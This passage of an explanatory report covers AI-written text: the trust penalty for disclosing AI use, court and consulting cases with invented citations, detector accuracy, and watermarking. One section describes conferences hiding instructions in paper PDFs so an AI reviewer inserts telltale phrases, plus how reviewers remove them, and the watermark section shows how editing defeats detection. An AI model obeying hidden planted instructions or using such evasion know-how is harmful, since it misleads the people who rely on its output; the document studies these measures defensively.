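Another survey found that six in ten dating app users believe they have read an AI-written message. That is compatible with the Michigan results, because people may know that such messages exist and still not wonder whether AI wrote the one they are reading. The experiments also used imaginary situations and single messages that AI had written in full. In a chat that lasts for weeks, a match has many more chances to notice something odd.

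### What dating platforms do

Match, Hinge and Bumble do not screen for AI-written messages, according to The Next Web. Their policies forbid AI-manipulated photos but not AI-generated text. Match Group's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, told Bloomberg that there is "not much we can do" about coaching that happens outside the app. A platform cannot see what a user asks ChatGPT in another window, but it could still state a rule on AI-written messages, which would at least tell honest users what their matches expect.

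It would be hard to write a rule on AI help in dating that pleased everyone. Match Group surveyed about 1,000 American singles aged 18 to 39 in 2026. According to Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help*, roughly 64% said AI helps them with their profiles and with starting and continuing conversations, while 47% viewed AI negatively in romantic relationships, so some people must hold both views.

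Ante argues that a ban would be hard to enforce and could hurt people who use AI because of anxiety or a language barrier. He prefers optional disclosure that a match can verify. This would suit the woman who wanted help with her English, who has a sympathetic reason to give. Others would have little reason to disclose, given how the Michigan participants rated senders they knew had used AI. Molnar also doubts that people would disclose, since AI users avoid a bad impression "unless they admit that they used AI."

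### What disclosure costs at work

Professionals face a similar penalty. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. The basic design compares how much people trust someone who discloses using AI for a task with how much they trust someone who does not mention it. Disclosure reduced trust in every experiment. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

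- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less after disclosure.

The grading experiment also included a professor who had used a human teaching assistant. Students trusted that professor more than the one who used AI (Glessmer, 2025), so delegation alone does not explain the lower trust. Doubts about the software do not fully explain it either, because people trusted a person who used AI even less than an AI system doing the same task alone. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) suggests that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work looks less legitimate once they hear that AI did part of it.

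Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. According to the abstract of *The transparency dilemma*, the journal article on the experiments, it also fell when others already knew that AI was involved, so drawing attention to AI use seems to reduce trust somewhat by itself. But trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use.

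Later studies mostly agree. In an experiment from *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Average trust in the director was 2.81 when nobody mentioned AI and 2.38 when he had disclosed using ChatGPT. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.8. A supplementary experiment found the same pattern. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that readers also value creative writing less when they believe AI helped, and that several methods of reducing this penalty failed.

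In spring 2026, the software company Atlassian showed 961 American office workers the same email from an imaginary colleague. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project if a note disclosed AI use. When the note said AI had "saved me time", 43% would recommend the colleague, compared with 51% when it said the colleague had used AI to support the team and the client. Both rates were lower than when the colleague did not mention AI.

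Disclosing AI use does not always reduce trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when the summaries disclosed AI involvement, and many of the experts supported disclosure on principle. When they did not know who had written a summary, they started looking for robotic phrases and paid less attention to the science. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, also concludes that trust does not always fall, and that the level of detail in the disclosure matters.

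The penalty may therefore depend on what people in a field regard as normal. Schilke and Reimann expect it to weaken as AI use becomes typical. Atlassian found that participants whose own teams celebrated AI saw AI users as hardly any lazier. But those participants were not randomly assigned to their teams, and people who like AI may choose such workplaces. Atlassian also sells workplace software, so it has an interest in persuading companies to celebrate AI. Frequent AI use alone does not seem to remove the penalty, because frequent users in the 13 experiments also penalised disclosure.

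### Whether some people pay more

Women may lose more than men by disclosing that they used AI at work. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed identical Python code. When they believed that its author had used AI, their average rating of the author's competence fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, while their rating of the code itself barely changed. The competence rating fell by 0.83 points for female authors and 0.41 for male ones, according to Dataconomy (2025). LeadDev reports that male engineers who did not use AI themselves were the harshest, rating women who used it 26% less competent.

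The difference between women and men is less certain than the penalty. The 0.42-point gap has a margin of error of about ±0.48 points, based on a rough calculation from the published averages, so it could be due to chance. The 26% figure comes from a smaller group, so it is presumably even less precise.

Two other sources suggest the same. Pringle (2026) reports a study by Zehra Chatoo, a former Meta strategist, who used AI to create identical résumés and found that people were more critical of AI use when the résumé had a woman's name. Lean In, which campaigns for women at work, found that men were nearly 30% more likely than women to receive praise for using AI. Men also use AI more, which may account for some of that gap. It is likely but not certain that women are judged more harshly than men for using AI.

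There is less evidence about seniority. Acar and colleagues found a larger penalty for older workers, but older workers are not always senior. Schilke and Reimann's experiments included supervisors and subordinates, and both lost trust by disclosing AI use.

### When silence pays

These results give people a reason to say nothing. Suppose that disclosing AI use would cost someone *D*, that exposure by someone else would cost *E*, and that the chance of exposure is *p*. Silence costs less on average if

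*p* × *E* < *D*

which means that *p* must be below *D*/*E*.

As an example with invented amounts, a designer earns $10,000 a year from one client. If she discloses her AI use, the client gives her 20% less work, which costs her $2,000. If she says nothing and the client finds out, she loses half the work, or $5,000. Saying nothing costs her less on average if the chance of the client finding out is below 2,000/5,000 = 40%. At a 10% chance, it costs her an average of $500, compared with $2,000 for disclosing. However, a 20% fall in trust need not mean a 20% fall in income.

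Silence can become the more expensive choice if she keeps working for the same client. If she does ten jobs and each has a separate 10% chance of exposing her, the chance that the client finds out is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Silence would then cost her about $3,300 on average, more than disclosing once at the start. A dating app user who sends a few messages to a stranger has little to fear from exposure, but one who hopes for a relationship will eventually have to talk to the match without AI.

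If the penalty for disclosing AI help is indeed twice as large for women as for men, and the penalty for being exposed is the same, then staying silent is worthwhile for women at up to twice the chance of exposure that it is for men. Women would then lose more than men by obeying a disclosure rule.

The condition covers only self-interest, but many people also care about honesty for its own sake. In a separate Atlassian survey of 1,006 American office workers, nearly 80% said they were open with managers and colleagues about their AI use. Perhaps some of them work where disclosure does them little harm. Schilke and Reimann warn that a mandatory disclosure rule needs strong enforcement, because otherwise it harms the people who obey it and spares those who stay silent.

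### Duties to a court and a client

Canada's Federal Court requires anyone who uses generative AI to create content for a court filing to declare it in the first paragraph, but lawyers appear to ignore the rule. The court promises that a declaration will not, by itself, count against them, which should keep *D* low. Chief Justice Paul Crampton said in CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’* that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 declared AI use. He has also said that when speakers at legal conferences ask who is using AI, more than half the room raise their hands. Some of those lawyers may use it only for other work, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

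In 2025 the court penalised a lawyer personally for the first time under this rule. He had relied on Visto.ai, a legal research tool, in an immigration case called *Hussein*. His submissions cited two cases that did not exist and misstated a legal test. When the court could not find the cases, it asked for copies. He described the cases as "mis-cited" and admitted using AI only after the court had issued four directions. McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025) reports that Associate Judge Catharine Moore called this an attempt to mislead the court and "to conceal the reliance". She said she might have been more sympathetic if he had explained himself at the first request.

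In her order for the Federal Court of Canada (2025), Moore wrote that the real issue was "the failure to declare that use", not the use of AI. She ordered the lawyer to pay C$100. He had apologised and had not charged his client, and the government's lawyers had also failed to respond to the court. Still, a C$100 penalty is too small to deter anyone, even if exposure were certain. Crampton later warned that the court would not hesitate to impose higher costs or begin contempt proceedings (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*).

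Ontario's courts instead require lawyers to certify that every authority they cite is authentic, whether or not they used AI. This meets the judge's needs more directly, since the judge has to know that the cases exist and is not testing whether the lawyer can write unaided. Declaring AI use is still useful because it warns the other side to check the citations carefully. Yukon's Supreme Court has required disclosure since 2023 and added a certification duty in 2026, according to Law360 Canada.

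Deloitte's duty to an Australian client was less explicit. The country's employment department hired the firm for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties. In a letter that the Australian Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte says the employment department had agreed that the firm could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse code. Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The July 2025 report contained an invented quotation from a judge and references to works that do not exist.

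Because the department had agreed to one use of AI, it could reasonably think it had been told about every use, which makes Deloitte's silence about the other more misleading. The use of AI for citations became known after academics raised concerns and a newspaper asked Deloitte about four false references. In a revised version in September, Deloitte disclosed that it had used generative AI, according to Fortune (2025). The department later rebuked Deloitte for claiming it had admitted its AI use, and Deloitte corrected the claim, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte* (2025).

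Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true, but the department had paid for an independent review, and readers cannot check a claim against a source that does not exist. CFO Dive reports that the firm refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract. By December 2025 the finance department was reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The government also plans standard contract clauses that require contractors to be open about their use of generative AI and hold them fully responsible for the work, according to the Oberon Review.

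## Detecting AI help from the finished work

Deloitte's report and the immigration lawyer's submissions both cited sources that do not exist, an error readers can catch by looking up the citations. Most AI-written text contains no such error. Someone who has only the finished text to judge can run it through a detector, which is software that estimates whether AI wrote it.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

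One early method measures how predictable the words are. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of *N* words, these probabilities combine into a single number, the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(word | earlier words))

If three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their perplexity is 4. Replacing the third word with a surprising one of probability 0.001 raises the perplexity to 20. Language models tend to choose probable words, so AI text usually has low perplexity.

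A lot of formal human prose also has low perplexity. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured this in Czech. Human texts from a national corpus had a typical perplexity of about 27, while their GPT-4o counterparts had about 8.5. But thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, scored about 10. A detector that relied on perplexity alone would probably mistake many of those abstracts for AI text.

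Other detectors learn from examples to distinguish human from AI writing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the commercial detector Pangram as a neural network trained on human texts and AI texts that closely match them. Pangram's makers also look for human texts that it wrongly flags and retrain it on those. Descriptions of its competitor GPTZero conflict. The research group Epoch AI says it relies on perplexity and on how much the perplexity varies within a text, while the peer-review paper describes it as a trained neural network, like Pangram. Outsiders can't check which description is right because the product is closed.

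Either kind of detector gives the text a score and labels it "AI" if the score reaches a set threshold. Raising the threshold protects honest writers by lowering the false positive rate on human texts, but it also lowers the detection rate, which is the share of AI texts correctly flagged. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that an institution first decide what false positive rate it will tolerate, such as 0.5%, and then set the threshold to achieve it.

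A detector score of 98% could be an estimate of the share of sentences that look AI-written, or a rank within some reference collection, according to *Who Wrote This?* (2026). It does not mean a 98% chance that AI wrote the text. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram best separated human from AI writing at a threshold of 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A restaurant review that scored 0.01 would therefore count as AI, although a reader might take that score to mean "1% likely".

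### How accurate the detectors are

Early detectors were poor. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a 2023 test of fourteen detectors, none of which reached 80% accuracy overall. A newer re-test found real improvement, with few false positives.

In 2025 Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from news to résumés, and matching passages by four AI models. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of human passages in every genre. GPTZero and Originality.ai stayed below 3%, while the open-source detector flagged between 31% and 78%. These results make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's thresholds using the same passages they tested it on.

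Epoch AI's comparison avoids this problem by using each detector's verdict at its default setting. It is the best independent test of recent commercial detectors, and it covers the versions available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three AI models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 297 passages from simple prompts and another 297 in imitation of the human authors.

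| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | AI passages missed, simple prompt (of 297) | AI passages missed, imitation (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 |

Detectors now catch nearly all AI text that nobody has tried to disguise. In the imitation test, they missed 10% to 18% of passages overall and about a quarter of the scientific ones. Finding no false positives in 495 passages is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The rate may also be higher for nervous first-year students, who may write more like an AI than published authors do.

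A larger test of Pangram supports the low false positive rate. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. But it missed 26% to 45% of abstracts that an AI had rewritten, depending on the field, and the share it missed also varied a lot with the version of the AI model. Editing generally makes AI text harder to detect, so a low score does not show that a student worked alone.

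Detectors also can't distinguish permitted help from forbidden help. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. When an AI improved the prose of the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%, although people had supplied all the ideas. A detector could easily flag a student whose course allows AI polishing, and it may miss a disguised essay written entirely by AI.

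### Mixed essays and chatbots as detectors

Much student work now mixes human and AI writing. Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University ran 81 essays, ranging from entirely human to entirely AI-written, through Turnitin, a detector that many universities use. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays. It was much worse at estimating the share of AI text in mixed essays, often overestimating it in essays with 15% to 40% AI text and consistently underestimating it in those with 70% or more.

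This matters because the percentage can affect the penalty. If an essay is 20% AI-written and Turnitin reports 35%, at least 15% of the text is the student's own writing mislabeled as AI. Turnitin replied that its scores rise with the amount of AI writing, that it keeps false positives under 1%, and that it does not report scores below 20%. It also fairly objected that the study used a small set of artificially mixed essays.

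Asking a chatbot whether it wrote an essay is much less reliable than using a good detector. *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (Burger, Talley and Trotter, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on answers to computing questions. Each model recognised at least 92% of the ordinary AI answers, including its own. But GPT-4 also labelled 22 of the 25 human texts AI-generated, while Gemini mislabelled eight and Claude seven. GPT-4 reported an average confidence of 90% when it was right and 89% when it was wrong. When the researchers told Gemini to write 25 answers that didn't sound like an AI, it failed to recognise 24 of them.

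The tests date from May and June 2025, and the researchers checked each text only once per model. Still, a tool that labels nearly everything as AI-written is useless as evidence, even though it will catch nearly every cheat. In *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's answers have "no basis in fact" when it is asked whether it wrote a text. The same page says that AI detectors don't work, partly because one that OpenAI tried to build labelled Shakespeare as AI-generated. That claim is out of date for the best commercial detectors, at least on undisguised text.

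### Writers working in a second language

The best-known complaint about detectors comes from a 2023 Stanford study of seven of them. On average, they wrongly flagged 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by Chinese students, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023). The same detectors wrongly flagged about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes a chapter on the study, suggests that the detectors flagged the Chinese students' essays for their low perplexity, because people with a limited vocabulary in a second language use more predictable words.

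Newer tests give more mixed results than the 61% figure critics still cite. Al Ali and colleagues ran the same 91 essays through Plagramme, a current commercial detector, which flagged 23.1% of them and none of the American essays. That rate is much better than in 2023 but still far too high for accusing anyone. In Czech, Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by non-native writers and 1% of those by native writers, a difference too small to be meaningful. The non-native writers' Czech was less predictable than native schoolchildren's, probably because language models assign low probability to grammatical mistakes.

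Evidence from real applications is more reassuring. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on essays from applicants to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2025. GPTZero flagged 0.1% of the essays from 2020 and 2021, and the false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. However, the published rates imply that GPTZero flagged only about 30 applicants across the three cycles before AI use took off, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Applicants to a selective programme probably also write better English than many undergraduates.

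False positive rates depend heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native English speakers, using the records of a professional editing service. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing raised the rate for one detector from 25% to 32% and lowered it for another from 17% to 8%. The study had no native writers for comparison and did not include the main commercial detectors, so it shows that some detectors respond to style but does not show that all are biased.

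*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that if some students naturally write like an AI, any useful detector that sees only the text must wrongly flag some of their work, however much it improves. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how many students write that way. Pangram's one error in 5,000 abstracts suggests that the number can be small, at least in academic prose.

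### What a false positive rate means for a class

Suppose 1,000 students each submit one essay, and 90 of them used hidden AI help, the 9% rate from the *Science* study of American students. A detector that catches 90% of these cases flags 81 students. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 9 of the 910 honest students, so about one in ten flagged students is innocent. If the rate is 5%, it flags about 46 honest students, and over a third of those flagged are innocent.

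As in chess, the innocent share also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all students who used hidden help. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *q* the false positive rate, then Bayes' theorem gives:

innocent share of flagged students = *q*(1 − *b*) / [*q*(1 − *b*) + *db*]

The table applies this to three base rates, with *d* still at 90%.

| Students who used hidden help | Innocent share of those flagged, *q* = 1% | Innocent share of those flagged, *q* = 5% |
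|---|---|---|
| 20 in 1,000 | 35% | 73% |
| 90 in 1,000 | 10% | 36% |
| 220 in 1,000 | 4% | 16% |

Hardly any teacher knows which row of the table applies to a particular class.

Small error rates also add up over many papers. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* reports that Vanderbilt University put 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, calculated that a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 750 wrongly flagged papers, and switched the detector off. At the same rate, a student who writes 40 honest essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. If the errors depend on the student's style instead, fewer students are wrongly flagged, but the same ones are flagged repeatedly, and a second flag adds little evidence of AI use.

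Detectors are much better at measuring AI use in a large group than at judging one person. In the admissions data, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from under 1% of applicants in 2020 and 2021, and from 56% in 2025. The programme forbade AI, and applicants signed a declaration that they had not used it. At the earlier rate, false positives would account for less than one percentage point of the 2025 figure.

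### Why a score is weak evidence in a hearing

A disciplinary panel has to decide whether one student broke a rule. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) argues that nobody can interpret a detector's score without assuming how common violations are, and that "insufficient evidence" should be an acceptable result. Even a correct flag may show only that the student used AI in a way the course allowed.

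The student can't easily dispute the score either. In an ordinary plagiarism case, the panel can compare the essay with the source it copied, but a detector doesn't provide a source. The detector's maker can also change it without notice, so a later check may give a different result. Turnitin aims to keep false positives under 1%, a far looser standard than FIDE applies to chess players when the only evidence is statistical.

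Adding a second detector helps less than it seems to. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero and found that they disagreed on 118 of 1,000 news articles. Even when they agree, they may be reacting to the same features of the writing. Human suspicion is even less accurate. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely essays were to be AI-written. Their ratings would rank an AI essay as more likely to be AI-written than a human essay about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

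In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a New York court overturned a finding against a student whose essay Turnitin's detector had scored at 100%. Newsday reported that the judge called Adelphi University's decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record. The student had also claimed that the university denied him a fair hearing, according to the law firm Steptoe, so the case concerned the university's procedure as well as the detector.

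The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, has criticised universities that relied too heavily on detectors, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. Its guidance requires universities to show accused students all the relevant evidence, including detector reports (OIA). OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes a postgraduate whose essay was flagged by Turnitin and contained references that seemed to be invented. The student produced earlier drafts and the correct sources, but the university still upheld the allegation. False references deserve more weight than a detector's score, because a panel can check them and ask the student to explain them.

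### Hidden text as a trap

A judge who prepares in advance can get much stronger evidence from the finished text. One method is to hide an instruction in a document where an AI will read it but a person won't see it. If the AI follows the instruction, its answer will contain words that an honest writer would almost never choose.

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used this trap on the researchers who review its papers. Reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, and Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organisers assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the trap worked:

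1. The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They added hidden text to the paper's PDF, telling any AI to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the Policy A reviews for the phrases.
4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only reporting it.

The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people, and those reviews made up about 1% of all reviews at the conference. Of the people caught, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own work considered, as ICML expects of some authors. The organisers rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers. Their original post had wrongly tied the papers to all 506, and they corrected it a week later.

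The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 1 in 10,000. If half of the conference's roughly 80,000 reviews came under Policy A, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 400. The trap is much safer because the organisers picked the phrases at random and can calculate the odds of a coincidence, while a detector's error rate comes from tests on other people's writing.

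However, the organisers say the trap may catch only the most careless users, who give the whole PDF to an AI and paste in what comes back. Most models they tried followed the hidden text over 80% of the time, but a reviewer could find and remove it, or reword the review. The share of reviewers who broke the ban is therefore probably well above what the trap found. A match also proves only that the reviewer used an AI, not that the review was bad or that the AI did all the work.

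A badly designed trap can harm honest people. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) lists "The claims of the paper" as one of NeurIPS's telltale phrases. An honest reviewer could easily write that, so it is much weaker evidence than ICML's random pairs unless other signs support it. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, converted a paper to Word, saw the hidden text and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put it there. Text hidden in an assignment could similarly mislead blind students, whose screen readers might read it aloud as part of the question.

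Auer also objects that such a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages trust. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI. The objection is weaker at ICML, where reviewers had agreed to the ban and could have asked for the other policy. Students rarely get that choice, so teachers have more reason to warn them that assignments may contain traps, even though some students would then look for them.

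## Proving how work was done

Avoiding a trap or getting a low detector score does not show that a student wrote their own essay. To clear their name, an honest student needs evidence of how they wrote it, and it is usually too late to create that evidence after someone accuses them.

Attestation is evidence of how a person did a piece of work, created before or during the work itself. For example, an invigilator who watches a candidate write an exam can vouch for the script afterwards. An AI detector can only infer the script's origin from its style. Attestation avoids that guesswork, but it covers only what somebody watched or recorded.

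### Supervised rooms and devices

A supervised exam supports the claim that the candidate wrote the script without outside help. Invigilators check candidates' identities, keep devices out and watch the candidates write. The method fails when a device gets in. Besides smart glasses, *AI-Assisted Devices in University Written Examinations* lists tiny earpieces and cameras disguised as everyday objects, some of which cost less than £20.

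Remote supervision replaces the invigilator with software that monitors the candidate's webcam and screen. This saves travel, but it films people in their homes and can't show a phone outside the camera's view. Candidates also have looser attitudes to cheating at home. The same preprint cites a 2019 study in which 71% of distance-learning students had used notes during an online exam and considered this trivial or not cheating.

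The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) introduced remote exams during the pandemic, but since March 2026 it has required candidates to sit most exams in person. It has 257,900 members and more than 500,000 students, according to The Accountant. ACCA emailed students about the change in autumn 2025, according to PQ Magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!* (2025). Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that ACCA thinks AI has pushed cheating to a "tipping point", and that it still allows exceptions for reasons such as medical need or the lack of an available exam centre.

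In The Hans India's *ACCA Ends Online Exams Over AI Cheating Concerns*, ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, acknowledges that people can cheat in exam halls too, with formulas written on arms, things hidden in socks, and mirrors. But an invigilator can at least look at a candidate's arm, so ending online exams seems right for a qualification that employers rely on. The change is harder on candidates who live far from a centre. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, students said that Northern Ireland had one centre and Devon and Cornwall had none, and one described a 280-mile round trip.

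Universities are making a change similar to the one some employers have made to interviews. Igor Chirikov, who led the *Science* study of students' AI use, told Kapoor that supervised oral and handwritten exams are gaining ground. But in November 2026, England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE published research, drawing on 244 staff and 91 students, which found that "a significant proportion" of assessments are unsupervised. It also found that students can complete many of these to a high standard by using AI, with little engagement, according to *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026).

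Chirikov objects to moving all assessment into exam rooms because exams test only a narrow group of skills. A student can't show in a three-hour exam that they can spend three months on a research project, go wrong and recover. Universities need evidence from outside the exam room for that sort of work.

### Questions after submission

Teachers can question students about work they have handed in. An examiner might ask why the student chose a particular source, or change one number in a calculation and ask what follows. A student who never read their AI-written essay will struggle to answer questions about it. This questioning is a new supervised test. Good answers show that the student understands the work now, which is often what the teacher wanted to know, but they don't show how the student did it.

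A student who submits an AI's essay may still answer questions about it well after studying it carefully the night before, while an honest student may freeze or forget what they wrote six weeks earlier. Questioning also puts people with a speech impairment at a disadvantage unless they can type their answers. It works best face to face, like a job interview.

The main drawback is staff time, since questioning 200 students for 15 minutes each takes 50 hours. Questioning a random fifth of the class on each assignment would take 10 hours. A student who hid AI help in ten assignments would then have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of being questioned at least once, though they might still answer well. Random selection is also fairer than questioning only students whom a detector flags or a teacher suspects.

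### Drafts, keystrokes and declarations

Markus Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, wants universities to judge how students develop their work as well as how they defend it. Many word processors already save earlier versions of a document. More intrusive software records every keystroke, pause and paste. Such a record supports the claim that somebody entered the text gradually, with false starts and corrections, and it can help an honest student accused of cheating.

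A document's edit history doesn't show where the words came from. A student can read an AI's essay from a phone and type it in, adding a few mistakes. Separate draft files are even weaker evidence, because an AI can write an outline and two rough drafts as easily as a final version. Honest people can also look suspicious, because a student who writes by hand and then types up the result will leave a history with hardly any revisions.

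Saving drafts burdens students very little, but recording their keystrokes is a serious intrusion. Keystroke records include sentences the student deleted, the hours they work, and perhaps signs of a disability that slows their typing. Letting students keep the record themselves and show it only if challenged would reduce the intrusion, although students without a record would then be in a weaker position.

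Signed declarations are the easiest method and the least informative. A signature proves only that someone made a promise. If every student signs, including those who used AI, the judge can't tell from the declarations who used it. In the admissions study, a detector flagged more than half of the 2025 applicants, although all of them had signed a declaration.

A declaration might still deter some people through shame. *AI-Assisted Devices in University Written Examinations* cites a 2025 study of students' intentions to plagiarise with AI, in which shame, embarrassment and guilt were stronger deterrents than formal penalties. The study did not test declarations, so their deterrent effect is a guess.

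### How a text watermark works

With a watermark, the AI's maker creates the evidence. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and often several choices would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" are both fine. Normally a random number settles the matter. A watermark uses a secret key instead, and a simple version works like this:

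1. Before each word, a formula combines the key with the few words that came before and divides the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. The division changes at every step, so a word that the formula favours in one sentence may be unfavoured in the next.
2. Where several words would do equally well, the model tends to pick one from the favoured half.
3. Later, someone with the key repeats the division for each word of a text and counts how many words came from the favoured half.

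A person who doesn't know the key will hit the favoured half about half the time. In a text of 200 words, that means about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. If the test finds 130, then

*z* = (130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2

Someone writing without the key would get a count that high only about once in 70,000 texts.

This calculation has a big advantage over a detector's because its odds come from the key and don't depend on writing style. A student with a limited English vocabulary is therefore no more likely to fail the test than a novelist.

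Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The key and the preceding words determine each word choice, in place of a random number. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random to the players, but anyone who knows pi can check the record afterwards. Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference between the ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

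### Editing and length

Longer texts give stronger evidence. If 65% of the words in a 2,000-word essay come from the favoured half, the same share as in the example, *z* rises from 4.2 to about 13.

Editing weakens the mark quickly because each check depends on the preceding words too. Suppose the formula uses the three preceding words and a student changes a quarter of the words at random. A check still works only if the word and the three before it are all unchanged, which happens 0.75⁴ ≈ 32% of the time. In the 200-word example, the excess falls from 30 words to about 9, and *z* falls to about 1.3, which is too low to count as evidence. The 2,000-word essay would still have a *z* of about 4.2 with the same share of words changed.

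OpenAI found a similar drop when it tested its watermark, textGrain. At a target false positive rate of 1%, it detected the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages, but in only 17% once a quarter of the words had changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Detection should work better on whole essays than on these short passages. OpenAI says in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that text watermarking has "significant limitations".

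Some kinds of text can hardly be watermarked because they leave little choice of words. Only one correct answer can follow "2 + 2 =", and most computer code has to be exact. A watermark is therefore much less useful in a programming course than in a history course.

### What a watermark shows about the writer

Finding Claude's watermark shows that Claude was probably involved. It does not identify the user, and Anthropic says it cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Translation is the hardest case because Claude chooses every English word, so a student who writes an essay in Turkish and has Claude translate it will hand in a fully watermarked text. Light proofreading may leave too few marks to notice. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp et al., 2026) argues that in academic publishing, even perfect detection might correlate poorly with how much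 a person contributed intellectually. The same applies to coursework wherever the rules allow some AI help.

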